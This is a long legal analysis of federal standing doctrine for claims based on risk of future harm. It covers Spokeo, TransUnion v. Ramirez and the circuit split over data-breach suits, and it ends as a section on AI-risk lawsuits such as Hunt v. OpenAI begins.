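### *Spokeo* and the "risk of real harm"

In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a search engine for information about people, alleging that it had published false information about him in violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Justice Alito, writing for six of the eight justices then on the Court, held that a plaintiff whose statutory right has been violated must also have suffered a concrete harm to show an injury in fact.

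Alito added, however, that a "risk of real harm" can be concrete. He gave the example of some kinds of slander, for which courts have long awarded damages even when the harm is hard to prove or measure. The justices did not decide whether Robins had standing. As the legal site LexBlog noted, they sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to consider whether the violations created enough risk, and that court found standing.

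Robins was suing for statutory damages, so *Spokeo* seemed to mean that a large enough risk could support a claim for money.

### Sent reports and unsent letters

Kavanaugh, who had called risk "utterly abstract" in the tyre-pressure case, wrote the *TransUnion* opinion for five justices. He began with the requirement, also found in *Spokeo*, that a concrete harm must bear a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised.

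The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion sent out met this test. Their harm resembled defamation, in which someone damages a person's reputation by telling others something false. TransUnion objected that its alerts were technically true because they only called each person a "potential match". Kavanaugh replied that the resemblance did not have to be exact, and that being labelled a potential terrorist is much like being labelled a terrorist.

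The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business during the seven months. Defamation requires publication, meaning the statement must reach somebody else. Kavanaugh compared the alert to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer. The plaintiffs answered that TransUnion had shown the alerts to its own employees and to the firms that printed its letters. Kavanaugh said they had raised this argument too late and had no evidence that anyone at those firms had read the alerts. Thomas, in dissent, cited old cases in which dictating a libel to a stenographer, or handing it to a telegraph company, counted as publication.

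*Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* (Beske 2026), a law review article, criticises Kavanaugh's opinion for treating one element of defamation (falsity) as optional and another (publication) as essential. There is a sensible reason for the difference, though Kavanaugh didn't spell it out. A misleading alert can stop someone from buying a car as easily as a false one can, but an alert that nobody sees does no harm. The 6,332 class members whose alerts had not been seen therefore had to rely on the chance that somebody would see them.

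### The reckless driver

They argued that TransUnion could have sent their reports to a business at any moment, and that this risk was itself a concrete harm under *Spokeo*. Kavanaugh answered that *Spokeo* had cited *Clapper* for its statement about risk, and that the *Clapper* plaintiffs were seeking an injunction. A person at risk can ask a court to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". But, as in *Lyons*, a plaintiff must show standing for each remedy, and Ramirez had asked for statutory and punitive damages.

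Kavanaugh then adopted TransUnion's argument that a person exposed to a risk can sue for the harm if it occurs, and otherwise has nothing to be compensated for. He gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across lanes. She can sue him for damages if he hits her car, but if she gets home safely, that is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit".

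Making people wait until they are harmed to recover damages need not reduce what a careless company pays. Suppose that each report sent to a business does $10,000 of harm. If TransUnion compensates only the 1,853 people harmed, it pays about $18.5 million. If it instead compensates all 8,185 class members for the risk they faced at the start of the period, which was about 23% (1,853 in 8,185), each person receives about $2,264 and the total is the same. Requiring TransUnion to pay for both the risk and the harm would charge it twice.

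But that is true only if the people who are harmed find out and can prove who harmed them. Ramirez knew why he had lost the car only because a salesman told him. In Kavanaugh's example, the woman knows by the time she gets home whether the driver has hit her. Beske points out that the absence of harm there is "both knowable and known", and contrasts it with exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical linked to leukaemia. An exposed worker may have to wait decades to learn whether he will fall ill. Even then, he may struggle to prove that benzene caused the disease, or find that the deadline for suing has passed. If few such workers can collect damages, their employers have too little reason to be careful.

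The example also leaves out the disputed part of the case. It is easy to agree that the woman shouldn't win damages, because she has no ordinary claim against a driver who misses her. But Congress had given the 6,332 a claim. The state can also fine a reckless driver who has hit nobody, and the example doesn't help with the harder question of whether Congress may let the woman collect a similar penalty.

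Under the one exception Kavanaugh left, a risk may support a claim for damages if exposure to it causes a separate concrete harm. In a footnote, he mentioned the distress of knowing about the risk but took no position on whether that would be enough. Lower courts have interpreted the exception mainly in suits over stolen personal data. If distress does count, one person could have standing while another facing the same risk does not, because the first worries more.

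### People who did not know

The plaintiffs had not claimed to be distressed, and Kavanaugh thought most of them couldn't have been, because there was no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts in their files. If they had won, he wrote, many would have first learned that they were "injured" when they received a compensation cheque. He found it hard to see how a risk could give a plaintiff standing if the plaintiff didn't know about it.

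A plaintiff's ignorance of a danger is a good answer to a claim for distress, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. A family that doesn't know its boiler is leaking gas is in more danger than a family that knows, because the family that knows can leave.

The facts also complicate Kavanaugh's point, because everyone in the class had asked TransUnion for a copy of their credit file. TransUnion sent them the file with the alert removed, and a separate letter saying that their name was a potential match to the government list. So all 8,185 class members would have learned of the potential match if they read their mail. Kavanaugh replied that nobody except Ramirez had shown that they even opened the envelopes. Kagan, in dissent, found it curious to assume that people who had specifically requested their credit reports would not open them.

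The same lack of evidence defeated two other claims, that TransUnion had failed to disclose people's full files and failed to tell them how to dispute the alert. Kavanaugh held that only Ramirez had standing to bring them. He described them as complaints about the format of the letters, and said the other class members had not shown that a different format would have led them to correct their files. Thomas objected that the jury had found a wilful failure to disclose the information, which he considered more than a formatting error. He also noted that TransUnion charged businesses extra for reports with the alert, and had conceded that those businesses could sue if they paid for the alert and did not receive it.

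Testimony from other class members might have helped here. Ramirez's lawyers could have asked them whether they had opened the letters, what they understood, and whether they had put off applying for a loan. But TransUnion had left the alert out of the file it sent them, so it seems harsh to count their ignorance of the alert against them.

### 23% in seven months

Kavanaugh added that even if risk could support damages, these plaintiffs had not shown enough of it, because the chance that TransUnion would send out their reports was too speculative. Thomas responded that TransUnion had sent out reports on 1,853 people, "nearly 25 percent" of the class, in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if 25 percent was not.

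The exact figure, 22.6%, is about 45,000 times the 1-in-200,000 lifetime risk that was enough for standing in *NRDC*, although the plaintiffs there sought a rule change, not money. Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

Thomas asked what percentage of risk is enough for damages. Under the majority's main rule, no percentage is enough, not even 99%, until the harm occurs. The percentage matters only for an injunction or for Kavanaugh's alternative argument that the risk was too small in any case.

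The risk also depends on when it is measured. On January 1, 2011, a person picked at random from the class had about a 23% chance that TransUnion would send the alert to a business by late July. By the time of the trial, that period had passed and the parties had agreed on whose alerts had not been sent, so the chance for the 6,332 was zero. Thomas described the risk to which TransUnion had exposed them, while Kavanaugh asked what had resulted from it.

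But seven months was not the whole story. The plaintiffs were seeking damages for 46 months, the full period that the deadline for suing allowed, and they argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of the other reports during the remaining 39. If the rate was the same throughout, and each person's chance in one period was independent of the others, the chance that TransUnion had sent a given person's alert at least once in those 39 months was

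1 − 0.774^(39/7) ≈ 76%

That would be about 4,800 of the 6,332 people. The true figure was probably lower, because some people hardly ever borrow and because the seven months may have been unusually busy. The class consisted of people who had requested their credit files during those months, and people often do that when they are about to apply for credit. But even if the monthly rate was only a fifth as high in the other 39 months, TransUnion would have sent out the alerts of about 1,600 more people.

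Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but rejected it, because the plaintiffs had to prove at trial that TransUnion had actually sent their reports. Their lawyers could have asked the class members. Scalia had likewise told the groups in *Summers* to name an injured member, but the demand is more reasonable here because a past credit check, unlike a future skin cancer, leaves records that a lawyer can look for.

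### What Congress can no longer do

The decision matters much more because Kavanaugh went beyond the lack of evidence and explained why a plaintiff needs a concrete harm even when Congress has given them a right to sue. Congress can forbid conduct and let people sue over it, and judges should respect its view of what is harmful. It can also give legal protection to a real harm that the law used to ignore. But Kavanaugh wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact," so Congress cannot turn something harmless into an injury by passing a statute.

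Kavanaugh imagined a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of a federal law. The neighbour can sue, but a person in Hawaii can't, even if Congress has offered damages to anyone who wants to sue, because the pollution hasn't harmed them. Otherwise Congress could let almost anybody sue almost anybody for breaking almost any federal law. Kavanaugh thought this would also take power from the President, because executive officials decide which violations to pursue and, unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers, answer to the public for their choices.

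This narrows Kennedy's suggestion in *Lujan* that Congress could define new injuries. Chemerinsky (2021), in *What's Standing After TransUnion*, contrasts *TransUnion* with *Warth v. Seldin* (1975), in which the Court said Congress could create a right whose violation gives a plaintiff standing even without an injury that a court would otherwise recognise.

### Thomas's history and Kagan's deference

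Thomas, usually one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent, and the three liberal justices joined it. He argued that in the founding era, a person who sued over a duty owed to them individually, such as the duty to keep off their land, had to show only that the defendant had broken it. A trespasser who damaged nothing was still liable. Someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community, such as the duty not to overgraze public land, also had to show damage.

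Thomas argued that this also applied to rights created by legislatures. In 1790 the first Congress let copyright holders recover a fixed sum without showing that they had lost money. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story allowed a suit against a man who had built a patented machine, rejecting the defence that merely building it did no damage. Thomas concluded that the 6,332 class members had standing because the Act made TransUnion responsible to each consumer for the accuracy of that consumer's file. He also thought that *Spokeo* ruled out the majority's distinction between injunctions and damages, because *Spokeo* was a suit for damages and the Court had still told the Ninth Circuit to assess the risk of harm.

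Justice Thomas, in dissent, also argued that the majority's test leaves judges to choose which harms are real. He asked whether a person would have standing if TransUnion had flagged them as a potential child molester or put a racial slur on their report. The Court had accepted in *Lujan* that losing the chance to observe an animal species was an injury, so he wondered whether the class should have claimed an aesthetic interest in seeing an accurate credit report.

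Kavanaugh responded to the historical argument that Congress rarely let unharmed people sue before the 20th century, so judges had little reason to insist on a concrete harm. He also thought Congress could easily evade Thomas's distinction by rewording a duty to the community as a duty to individuals. For example, it could declare that every American has an individual right to clean air and water, and let each of them collect $100 from any business that pollutes anywhere in the country.

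Thomas did not directly answer this example. But the 6,332 class members differed from the person in Hawaii because TransUnion had flagged their own names as potential matches to the government's list, in files from which it sold reports. One can think that Congress may protect people from errors about themselves even if it may not recruit strangers to enforce the law.

Kagan, joined by Breyer and Sotomayor, took a position between the majority's and Thomas's. Unlike Thomas, she accepted *Spokeo*'s rule that a plaintiff needs a concrete harm or a risk of one. But she thought Congress was better than judges at recognising such harms and risks, so a court should override Congress's decision to allow a suit only when Congress "could not reasonably have thought" that the suit would help to compensate for the harm or prevent it. She expected her test to give the same results as Thomas's in nearly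 every case, and she accused the majority of turning standing from a doctrine of judicial modesty into a way for judges to take power from Congress.

The word "prevent" in Kagan's test would allow Congress to let people collect damages for being put in danger, because the threat of paying would make companies more careful. But the test would not obviously keep out the clean-air suits, because damages of $100 for every American would also discourage pollution.

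### The critics and the best defence

Sunstein objects that the Court now relies largely on the common law, the body of rules that judges developed in private disputes, to decide what counts as an injury. Congress created modern regulation partly because the common law did too little to protect consumers, workers and others. He likens this approach to *Lochner v. New York*, the discredited 1905 decision in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The comparison is a little too strong, because TransUnion still had to obey the Act and the 1,853 class members could still enforce it. Some conservatives have also criticized the decision. Jacob Phillips argued in the journal of the conservative Federalist Society that it put judges in the legislature's place.

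Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, criticize the "close relationship" test itself. They say that nobody can tell how close the relationship must be and that the common law keeps changing. Kavanaugh listed the disclosure of private information among the traditional harms, but privacy lawsuits grew out of an 1890 law review article, and the first court to consider the idea rejected it.

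They also argue that the Court misunderstood the harm of a false record. A person who learns of an error in their credit file may sensibly put off applying for a loan or a job until the bureau fixes it. No business then requests the report, so TransUnion never sends the alert, and the person looks unharmed because no report was sent. The majority's reasoning does have this gap, but the argument helps only people who knew about the alert.

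*TransUnion* makes it harder to enforce laws meant to prevent harm. In 2003 Congress barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt, because identity thieves could use discarded receipts. Customers could sue for up to $1,000. Beske argues that rewarding customers who noticed violations was the only realistic way to enforce the rule, since the regulator can hardly inspect every till in the country. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every court has held that a customer handed a receipt with too many digits has no injury. Congress can still let agencies fine the shops and let people seek injunctions against imminent and substantial risks, but neither works well once the customer has the receipt.

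Beske also contrasts *TransUnion* with *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, from the same term. Campus police had stopped a student from speaking about his religion, and the college later dropped its policy. Eight justices let him keep suing for nominal damages, a token sum that acknowledges a violation without proof of loss. The two decisions are easier to reconcile than she suggests, at least on risk, because the police had already silenced the student, while TransUnion had not yet sent the 6,332 class members' reports to any third party.

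The best defence of the decision is still Kavanaugh's own argument that damages compensate people, and a person whose danger has passed without any effect has nothing to be compensated for. On this view, a payment to them is a fine, and imposing fines is normally the government's job. Pincus and colleagues, whose organisation had backed TransUnion in the case, add that after *Spokeo* some lower courts had been finding injuries without requiring any real-world harm.

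The argument's weak point is its claim that private people may not collect fines. Justice Thomas noted in a footnote that the First Congress passed six statutes that let private informers sue over conduct that harmed the public and keep part of the penalty. The law professor Jonathan Siegel has proposed rewriting damages provisions along these lines, so that the plaintiff would sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. Congress might then be able to reward people for reporting a danger without treating it as a harm they had already suffered.

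Thomas also predicted that TransUnion's win might prove a "pyrrhic victory". The ruling keeps unharmed plaintiffs out of federal court, but the Act still gives them a claim, and state courts don't have to follow Article III. A Massachusetts appeals court found standing under the Act in 2024, and a California appeals court allowed a suit over debt collection without proof of concrete harm in 2025. Other state courts have chosen to move towards the federal rule. In November 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim under a federal statute because the risk of future injury was too speculative.

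## Stolen data and the risk of identity theft

When a hacker copies a company's customer files, the harm that the customers fear may come years later or never. A criminal can use a stolen Social Security number (the identifier that American banks, employers and tax officials use) to borrow money or claim a tax refund in someone else's name. He may also sell the number or never use it. The customers usually want to sue before any of this happens, and their lawyers usually sue on behalf of everyone in the files. Data breaches are so common that federal appeals courts have ruled on this kind of risk many times, and these cases have become the main ones in which courts consider when a risk counts as an injury.

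### Four thefts and a split

In December 2009 a hacker broke into the systems of Ceridian, a payroll company, and may have reached the records of about 27,000 employees at 1,900 firms. Two of those employees sued over the increased risk of identity theft, their distress, and the cost of monitoring their credit. In *Reilly v. Ceridian Corporation* (2011), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that they lacked standing. Judge Ruggero Aldisert, writing for the court, reasoned that they would be harmed only if the hacker had read, copied and understood the files, tried to use them, and succeeded. Until then, he wrote, their credit card statements were the same as if the hack had never happened.

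The employees compared themselves to people exposed to toxic chemicals, whom courts sometimes allow to sue before they fall ill. Aldisert saw two differences. A toxic chemical has already damaged the victim's cells, even if nobody yet knows what disease will follow. Judges are also less strict when lives are at stake, because a company can pay back stolen money later but can't compensate the dead. As he wrote, "The deceased, after all, have little use for compensation." *Reilly* is therefore a weaker precedent against plaintiffs who fear for their lives than against those who fear theft.

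Aldisert was less convincing when he wrote that there was no evidence that the intrusion was intentional or malicious, since the hacker had broken through a firewall. Ceridian's own letter to the employees had listed their names and Social Security numbers as part of "the information accessed".

The Seventh Circuit took a different view of hackers in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group, LLC* (2015). In 2013, malicious software at Neiman Marcus, a luxury department store, exposed about 350,000 customers' payment cards, and criminals soon used 9,200 of them. Judge Diane Wood held that customers could sue whether or not anyone had used their cards. Those with fraudulent charges had been reimbursed but had lost time dealing with them. The others were at risk because the hackers presumably meant to misuse the data: "Why else would hackers break into a store's database and steal consumers' private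 information?"

Neiman Marcus relied on *Clapper*, in which the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls. Judge Wood replied that the customers did not have to guess whether a theft had occurred, because the store admitted it. She also cited government auditors who had found that thieves may hold stolen data for a year or more before using it. If customers had to wait for a fraud before suing, the store could more easily blame somebody else's breach the longer they waited.

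Wood made one mistake in applying *Clapper*. She cited it when she wrote that the customers faced an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of injury, but Alito had quoted that phrase to reject it as too lenient. Her other basis, the "substantial risk" standard in footnote 5 of his opinion, was sounder. She also doubted two of the customers' other theories, that they had overpaid for clothes from a careless shop and that their data was a kind of property they had lost.

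In *Attias v. CareFirst* (2017), the D.C. Circuit agreed with Wood. Hackers had attacked the health insurer CareFirst in 2014 and reached the data of about 1.1 million people, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Will I Get Sued After a Data Breach?* (2017). The trial judge had dismissed the case as too speculative. The appeals judges read the complaint as alleging that Social Security and credit card numbers were stolen, which they thought plainly created a substantial risk of identity theft.

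The D.C. Circuit also held that the theft of names, birth dates, email addresses and insurance subscriber numbers was enough for standing. Moore & Van Allen's *D.C. Circuit Finds That Theft of Health Insurance Subscriber ID Numbers* explains that a criminal could use these to get medical treatment as somebody else and leave false entries in the victim's medical records. A bank can't refund this harm, so Aldisert's point about simple cash does not apply to every data theft.

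The fourth case, *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), concerned two losses of patient records at a veterans' hospital in South Carolina. A laptop with the unencrypted details of about 7,400 patients disappeared in February 2013, and in July 2014 the hospital discovered that four boxes of pathology reports on over 2,000 patients were missing too. Judge Albert Diaz, writing for the Fourth Circuit, held that neither group of patients had standing. The thief might have wanted only the laptop itself. After extensive discovery (the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other), the laptop patients had found no sign that anyone had opened the files. One of them had fraudulent charges on her credit card, but the laptop contained no card numbers.

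Diaz and Wood also disagreed about whether a company's offer of free credit monitoring is evidence of a real risk. Wood thought Neiman Marcus would not have paid for it if the risk were negligible. Diaz declined to draw that inference about the hospital, because organisations might stop making such offers if judges used them as evidence. He seems right, since a company might offer monitoring just to calm its customers. The patients asked the Supreme Court to review their case, but it refused in a brief order, *Beck v. Shulkin* (2017).

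### Beck and the one-in-three chance

The patients in *Beck* claimed a 33% chance of identity theft. Judge Diaz answered that, even if he accepted that figure, it fell "far short" of a substantial risk because more than 66% of the patients would suffer no harm.

If the figure was right, about 2,440 of the 7,400 laptop patients would have become victims. Each one's risk would have been about 66,000 times the 1-in-200,000 risk that was enough in *NRDC*. It would also have been much higher than the rate of fraud that the Neiman Marcus customers could document when they sued, which was 9,200 in 350,000, or 2.6%. (That rate could still rise, since the thieves had had only a few months.)

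The patients alleged that 33% of health-related data *breaches* result in identity theft. Diaz treated the figure as if it meant that 33% of *patients* would become victims, which is a much stronger claim, and did not use this difference as a reason to distrust the figure. If every breach exposed 7,400 people, and 33% of breaches led to a single fraud each, a patient's risk would be about 1 in 22,000.

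The patients also claimed that victims of data breaches are 9.5 times more likely than the average person to suffer identity theft. If both figures were correct, the average person's risk would be about 3.5%, and the missing data would account for most of the patients' 33% risk. Diaz replied that a general statistic is no evidence about a particular incident. That is a little too strong, because an average is some evidence about a case when little else is known. But hackers who seek out data probably raise the average, and nobody had shown that this thief was looking for data.

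Diaz would have done better to reject the 33% figure as unproven. Instead, he accepted it for the sake of argument and ruled it too low, and a later judge treated that ruling as setting a numerical threshold for the Fourth Circuit.

### The three factors of McMorris

In June 2018 an employee of Carlos Lopez & Associates, a company that provides mental health services to veterans, accidentally emailed all of its roughly 65 workers a spreadsheet containing the Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of about 130 current and former employees. Three of the people listed sued, and the company agreed to settle. The trial judge then raised the question of standing himself, decided that the three had none, and dismissed the case.

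One of them, Devonne McMorris, appealed. Judge Richard Sullivan, in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Assocs., LLC* (2021), wrote for the Second Circuit that the appeals courts disagreed less than people thought. None had explicitly ruled out standing based on a risk of identity theft, and even *Reilly* had distinguished the cases going the other way on their facts. He drew three factors from the earlier decisions:

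1. Did someone deliberately set out to get the data?
2. Has anyone already misused part of the same data, even if not the plaintiff's?
3. Is the data sensitive enough to create a high risk of identity theft?

Sullivan considered the first factor the most important, but none is necessary or enough alone. The third depends partly on whether the victim can make the data useless. A customer can cancel a stolen credit card in minutes, while a birth date is permanent and a Social Security number is hard to change. McMorris had only the third factor in her favour, and she lost. Her colleagues had received her data by mistake, and she had not alleged in time that any of it had left the company.

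Suppose hackers break into a chain of dental clinics and copy the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 200,000 patients. Three months later, 40 patients discover loans taken out in their names. Anna, a patient whose data nobody has used, sues the chain. All three factors favour her, so a Second Circuit judge would very probably find that she faces a substantial risk. Only 1 patient in 5,000 has reported fraud, but the second factor doesn't require any particular rate of fraud.

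Small changes to the facts would change the result. If a burglar took a clinic's laptop along with the waiting-room television, and nobody reported a fraud, Anna would have only the third factor and would probably lose, as the patients in *Beck* did. If hackers took only card numbers and the banks cancelled every card, she would have the first factor but not the third, and would probably lose. The hardest case is a deliberate hack of Social Security numbers with no known misuse.

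The first two factors overlap, because both are evidence of what the thief wants. Suppose that 5% of laptop thieves and 95% of hackers are after the data, and that a thief who is after it defrauds 30% of the people in the files. The risk to each person is then

laptop thief: 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%

hacker: 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%

If some patients suffer frauds that clearly come from the stolen files, the thief almost certainly wanted the data, and the risk rises to about 30% in both cases. So a few reported frauds should change a judge's mind about a missing laptop but barely matter after a hack. Sullivan quotes a related point from the D.C. Circuit's 2019 decision on the theft of federal employees' records, that the hacker's original intent matters much less once several victims have reported fraud.

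Three factors help to explain why data-breach plaintiffs have done better than many others who sue over a risk. The first step towards the harm has already happened, which the *Clapper* plaintiffs could not show. A thief also has the data and a motive to misuse it. Judges are usually skeptical when a harm depends on the choices of outsiders, but a thief's choices are fairly easy to predict. Finally, similar thefts have led to similar fraud many times before, so the plaintiffs don't have to rely on theory, as Wagner did when he sued over the collider.

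The past event matters a great deal, because the *Clapper* plaintiffs could point to a motive and a record too, and they still lost.

### Damages after TransUnion

Sullivan decided *McMorris* in April 2021. Two months later, the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that a risk of future harm can support an injunction but not, by itself, damages. This hurt data-breach victims, who gain little from an injunction. A judge can order a company to improve its security but can't make unknown criminals return a Social Security number.

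Kavanaugh had left open whether a risk could support a claim for damages if it caused some separate harm, such as distress. Lawyers for data-breach victims argued that it could, and three appeals courts soon accepted versions of this argument.

In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a criminal gang had stolen the data of a drug-services company's employees, including Social Security numbers and bank details, and posted it on the dark web. The trial judge dismissed Jennifer Clemens's suit under *Reilly*, but the Third Circuit revived it. According to Inside Class Actions' *Data Breach and the Dark Web* (2022), a law firm's blog post, Judges Joseph Greenaway and Cheryl Ann Krause distinguished *Reilly* as a case of purely hypothetical harm with no evidence that it was imminent. Greenaway, who had also been on the *Reilly* panel, and Krause held that someone who faces a substantial risk of identity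 theft can seek damages if the risk has also caused them a present harm. Clemens's distress, and the time and money she had spent protecting herself, met that test.

*Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023) arose after hackers stole the records of more than 75,000 patients from a home-delivery pharmacy in Massachusetts. Someone had filed a false tax return in Alexsis Webb's name, and the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, treated that as an ordinary present injury. Marsclette Charley had suffered no fraud, but the court held that she had standing too. She faced a substantial risk of fraud, partly because of what had happened to Webb, and she had spent time guarding against it that she could have used for something else, a loss the court compared to losing money.

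But the same judges held that Webb and Charley could not seek an injunction, because better security at the pharmacy would not stop the thieves who already had their data. So Charley, who was only at risk of fraud, could seek damages but not an injunction, the reverse of what Kavanaugh's rule suggests.

The Second Circuit went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh and McLennan* (2023). A hacker had obtained the name and Social Security number of Nancy Bohnak, a former employee of an insurance broker. She did not allege that anyone had misused the data. The judges held that the exposure of her data to the hacker was itself a concrete injury, because it resembled the public disclosure of private facts, for which people have long been able to sue. They also counted the time and money she had spent protecting herself as a separate basis for standing. They still used the *McMorris* factors to decide whether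 the risk of fraud was imminent, and found the first and third sufficient.

These decisions follow the wording of *TransUnion* but largely remove its restriction on damages claims, at least for data breaches. A person who knows they face a substantial risk of identity theft will nearly always worry or spend time checking bank statements, and under *Clemens* and *Webb* either is enough for standing to seek damages. The restriction still excludes mainly people who don't know about the theft, but companies usually have to notify them by law. That notice may itself cause the worry or lost time that gives them standing.

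One can defend the result because the worry and the lost hours are real, and requiring a substantial risk screens out people who worry about nothing. But standing then depends mostly on the size of the risk, which the Supreme Court said in *TransUnion* could not support damages alone.

### Holmes and the split in 2025

The Fourth Circuit chose a narrower approach in October 2025. Elephant, an insurance company, offered price quotes on its website. When a visitor entered a name, address and birth date, the quote form automatically filled in that person's driver's license number. Customers alleged that hackers had used this feature in the spring of 2022 to collect the license numbers of nearly 3 million people. Of the four named plaintiffs, Christopher Holmes and Jaime Cardenas had found their numbers on the dark web, but Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw had not.

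Judge Julius Richardson, in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), held that Holmes and Cardenas could seek damages but Bias and Shaw could not. Like the judges in *Bohnak*, he compared the harm to the public disclosure of private facts, but he required the disclosure to be truly public. A listing on the dark web meets that requirement because anyone with some computer skill can find it, but disclosure to a few hackers does not. In his view, the size of the audience changes the kind of harm, not only the amount.

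Elephant objected that it had not disclosed anything and was itself a victim of the hackers. Richardson replied that *TransUnion* requires a similar harm, but does not require the plaintiff to satisfy every element of the older legal claim. He gave the example of a person locked in a storage closet for a day. False imprisonment usually requires that the defendant meant to confine the victim, so intent affects whether he is liable, but it does not affect standing because the victim suffers the same harm either way.

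Richardson rejected the other injuries the plaintiffs claimed. Bias and Shaw feared that the hackers would publish their numbers too, but he thought they were in the same position as the 6,332 people whose alerts TransUnion had not sent. This comparison is doubtful. Those 6,332 people had lost after a trial, with no evidence that TransUnion had sent their reports, and the company was not trying to hurt them. Bias and Shaw were at the first stage of their case, and the criminals still had their numbers and had already published other people's.

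Holmes and Cardenas feared that somebody would buy their numbers and impersonate them. Richardson answered that a listing on the dark web is no more certain to find a buyer than one on eBay. He also read *Beck* as requiring a probability of at least 33%, and "presumably a good bit higher", for a risk to be substantial. Since no future fraud was imminent, the plaintiffs' distress and lost time did not give them standing either.

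A minimum of 33% would exclude most of the risks that people worry about, including nearly all the deadly ones. Richardson, who seems to have noticed this, suggested in a footnote that *Beck* might apply only to data breaches and similar cases, and that "substantial risk" might depend on expected value (probability multiplied by the size of the harm). He quoted a 1996 D.C. Circuit statement, which Stevens had also cited in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability to establish standing, but he took no position on whether this is still the law.

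He also cited *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp.*, which the Fourth Circuit had decided earlier in 2025. The plaintiff had been exposed to a toxic gas, and the judges held that *Beck* did not apply because her injury was physical and already existed. Aldisert had made the same distinction in *Reilly* 14 years earlier.

The courts therefore still disagree. Before 2021 they argued mainly about whether the risk of identity theft was large enough, and they now also argue about which present harms can turn that risk into a claim for damages. Bloomberg Law's *Elephant Insurance Faces Revived Class Suit Over License Hack* (2025) reported that *Holmes* had deepened two splits, one of them over driver's license numbers. In *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity Co.* (2023), the Seventh Circuit had dismissed a nearly identical case because a license number is neutral information and not embarrassing. Richardson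 pointed out that a Social Security number isn't embarrassing either, yet the Seventh Circuit seemed to accept that publishing one would be an injury.

Richardson wrote that he was joining the First, Second and Third Circuits. His rule is consistent with *Clemens*, where the gang had posted the data online, but harder to reconcile with *Bohnak*. Nancy Bohnak had no evidence that the hacker had shown her number to anyone else, so under Richardson's rule she would have lost, as Bias and Shaw did. If the dental breach were a deliberate hack with no known misuse, Anna could probably seek damages by suing in New York but not in Virginia.

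### *Risk and Anxiety*, and data that thieves already have

Solove and Citron argued in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), three years before *TransUnion*, that judges should treat both the risk of identity theft and the anxiety it causes as harms. They compare stolen data to a safe whose combination strangers have learned and nobody can change. Even if the safe has never been robbed, nobody would pay as much for it as for an identical safe whose combination is still secret. They also point out that courts have compensated people for similar harms in other areas of law, such as a doctor reducing a patient's chance of recovery, and that distress is the main harm in many traditional privacy cases.

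Their proposal would have judges consider how likely and how serious the future harm is, whether the victim's precautions were reasonable, and whether a reasonable person would be anxious, not only whether this plaintiff is. The exception in *TransUnion* might make standing depend on how much a particular plaintiff worries, and the proposal would prevent that.

The safe example shows why a risk can matter before it causes harm. But the same reasoning would give standing to the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, since most people would pay to have a false terrorist alert removed from their credit file. The Supreme Court has since rejected that conclusion for damages. A risk that lowers the value of something is also still a risk, so the argument does not refute Kavanaugh's complaint in the tyre-pressure case that every possible future harm can be described as a present one. The safe example differs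 from most cases of risk because something has already gone wrong with the safe.

A more practical objection is that thieves already have nearly everyone's data. In 2017 hackers stole the records of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, another of the big credit bureaus, and there have been many other breaches. If criminals could already buy Anna's Social Security number, the dental clinics may not have made her worse off.

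The strength of this objection depends on how the breaches interact. Suppose a person's data has leaked ten times and each leak independently creates a 1% chance of identity theft. The first nine together create a risk of 1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 8.6%, and the tenth adds another 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the first did. But if all ten leaks contain the same Social Security number and any criminal who wants it can already get it, the tenth adds almost nothing. Real breaches are somewhere in between. A second copy of a Social Security number probably matters little, while the first theft of someone's medical records or bank details creates a new danger. Judges who apply the third *McMorris* factor could therefore ask whether the data was sensitive and how much of it the thieves could already have bought.

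Earlier breaches also make it harder to prove who caused a fraud. If ten companies have lost the same person's number and each is equally likely to be the source, there is only a 10% chance that any particular one is responsible. Neiman Marcus made a similar argument, since hackers had attacked other shops during the same season. Wood answered that the customers needed only a plausible connection at that stage, and that when any of several defendants may have caused an injury, the law sometimes requires them to prove that they did not. Without a rule like hers, each of the ten companies could blame the other nine. Aldisert's assurance in *Reilly* that victims could recover their money after a fraud would then be of little use to people whose data has leaked many times.

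## Hunt v. OpenAI and federal suits over AI risk

Customers of a hacked company can at least show that the hack affected their own data. People who sue over the dangers of AI often can't point to a similar event, so they can seem to be bystanders who object strongly to AI. The leading case on bystanders is the US Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which concerned an abortion pill. A year later, a federal judge in Hawaii relied on it to dismiss *Hunt v. OpenAI*, in which an AI-safety advocate had tried to keep OpenAI's products out of the state.

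### Doctors who did not prescribe the pill

In 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. In 2016 it raised the limit for using the drug from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and cut the required visits to a doctor from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors sued in 2022, although they did not prescribe or use mifepristone and the FDA's rules did not require them to do anything. A trial judge in Texas ordered the drug off the market, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold and later held unanimously that none of the plaintiffs had standing.

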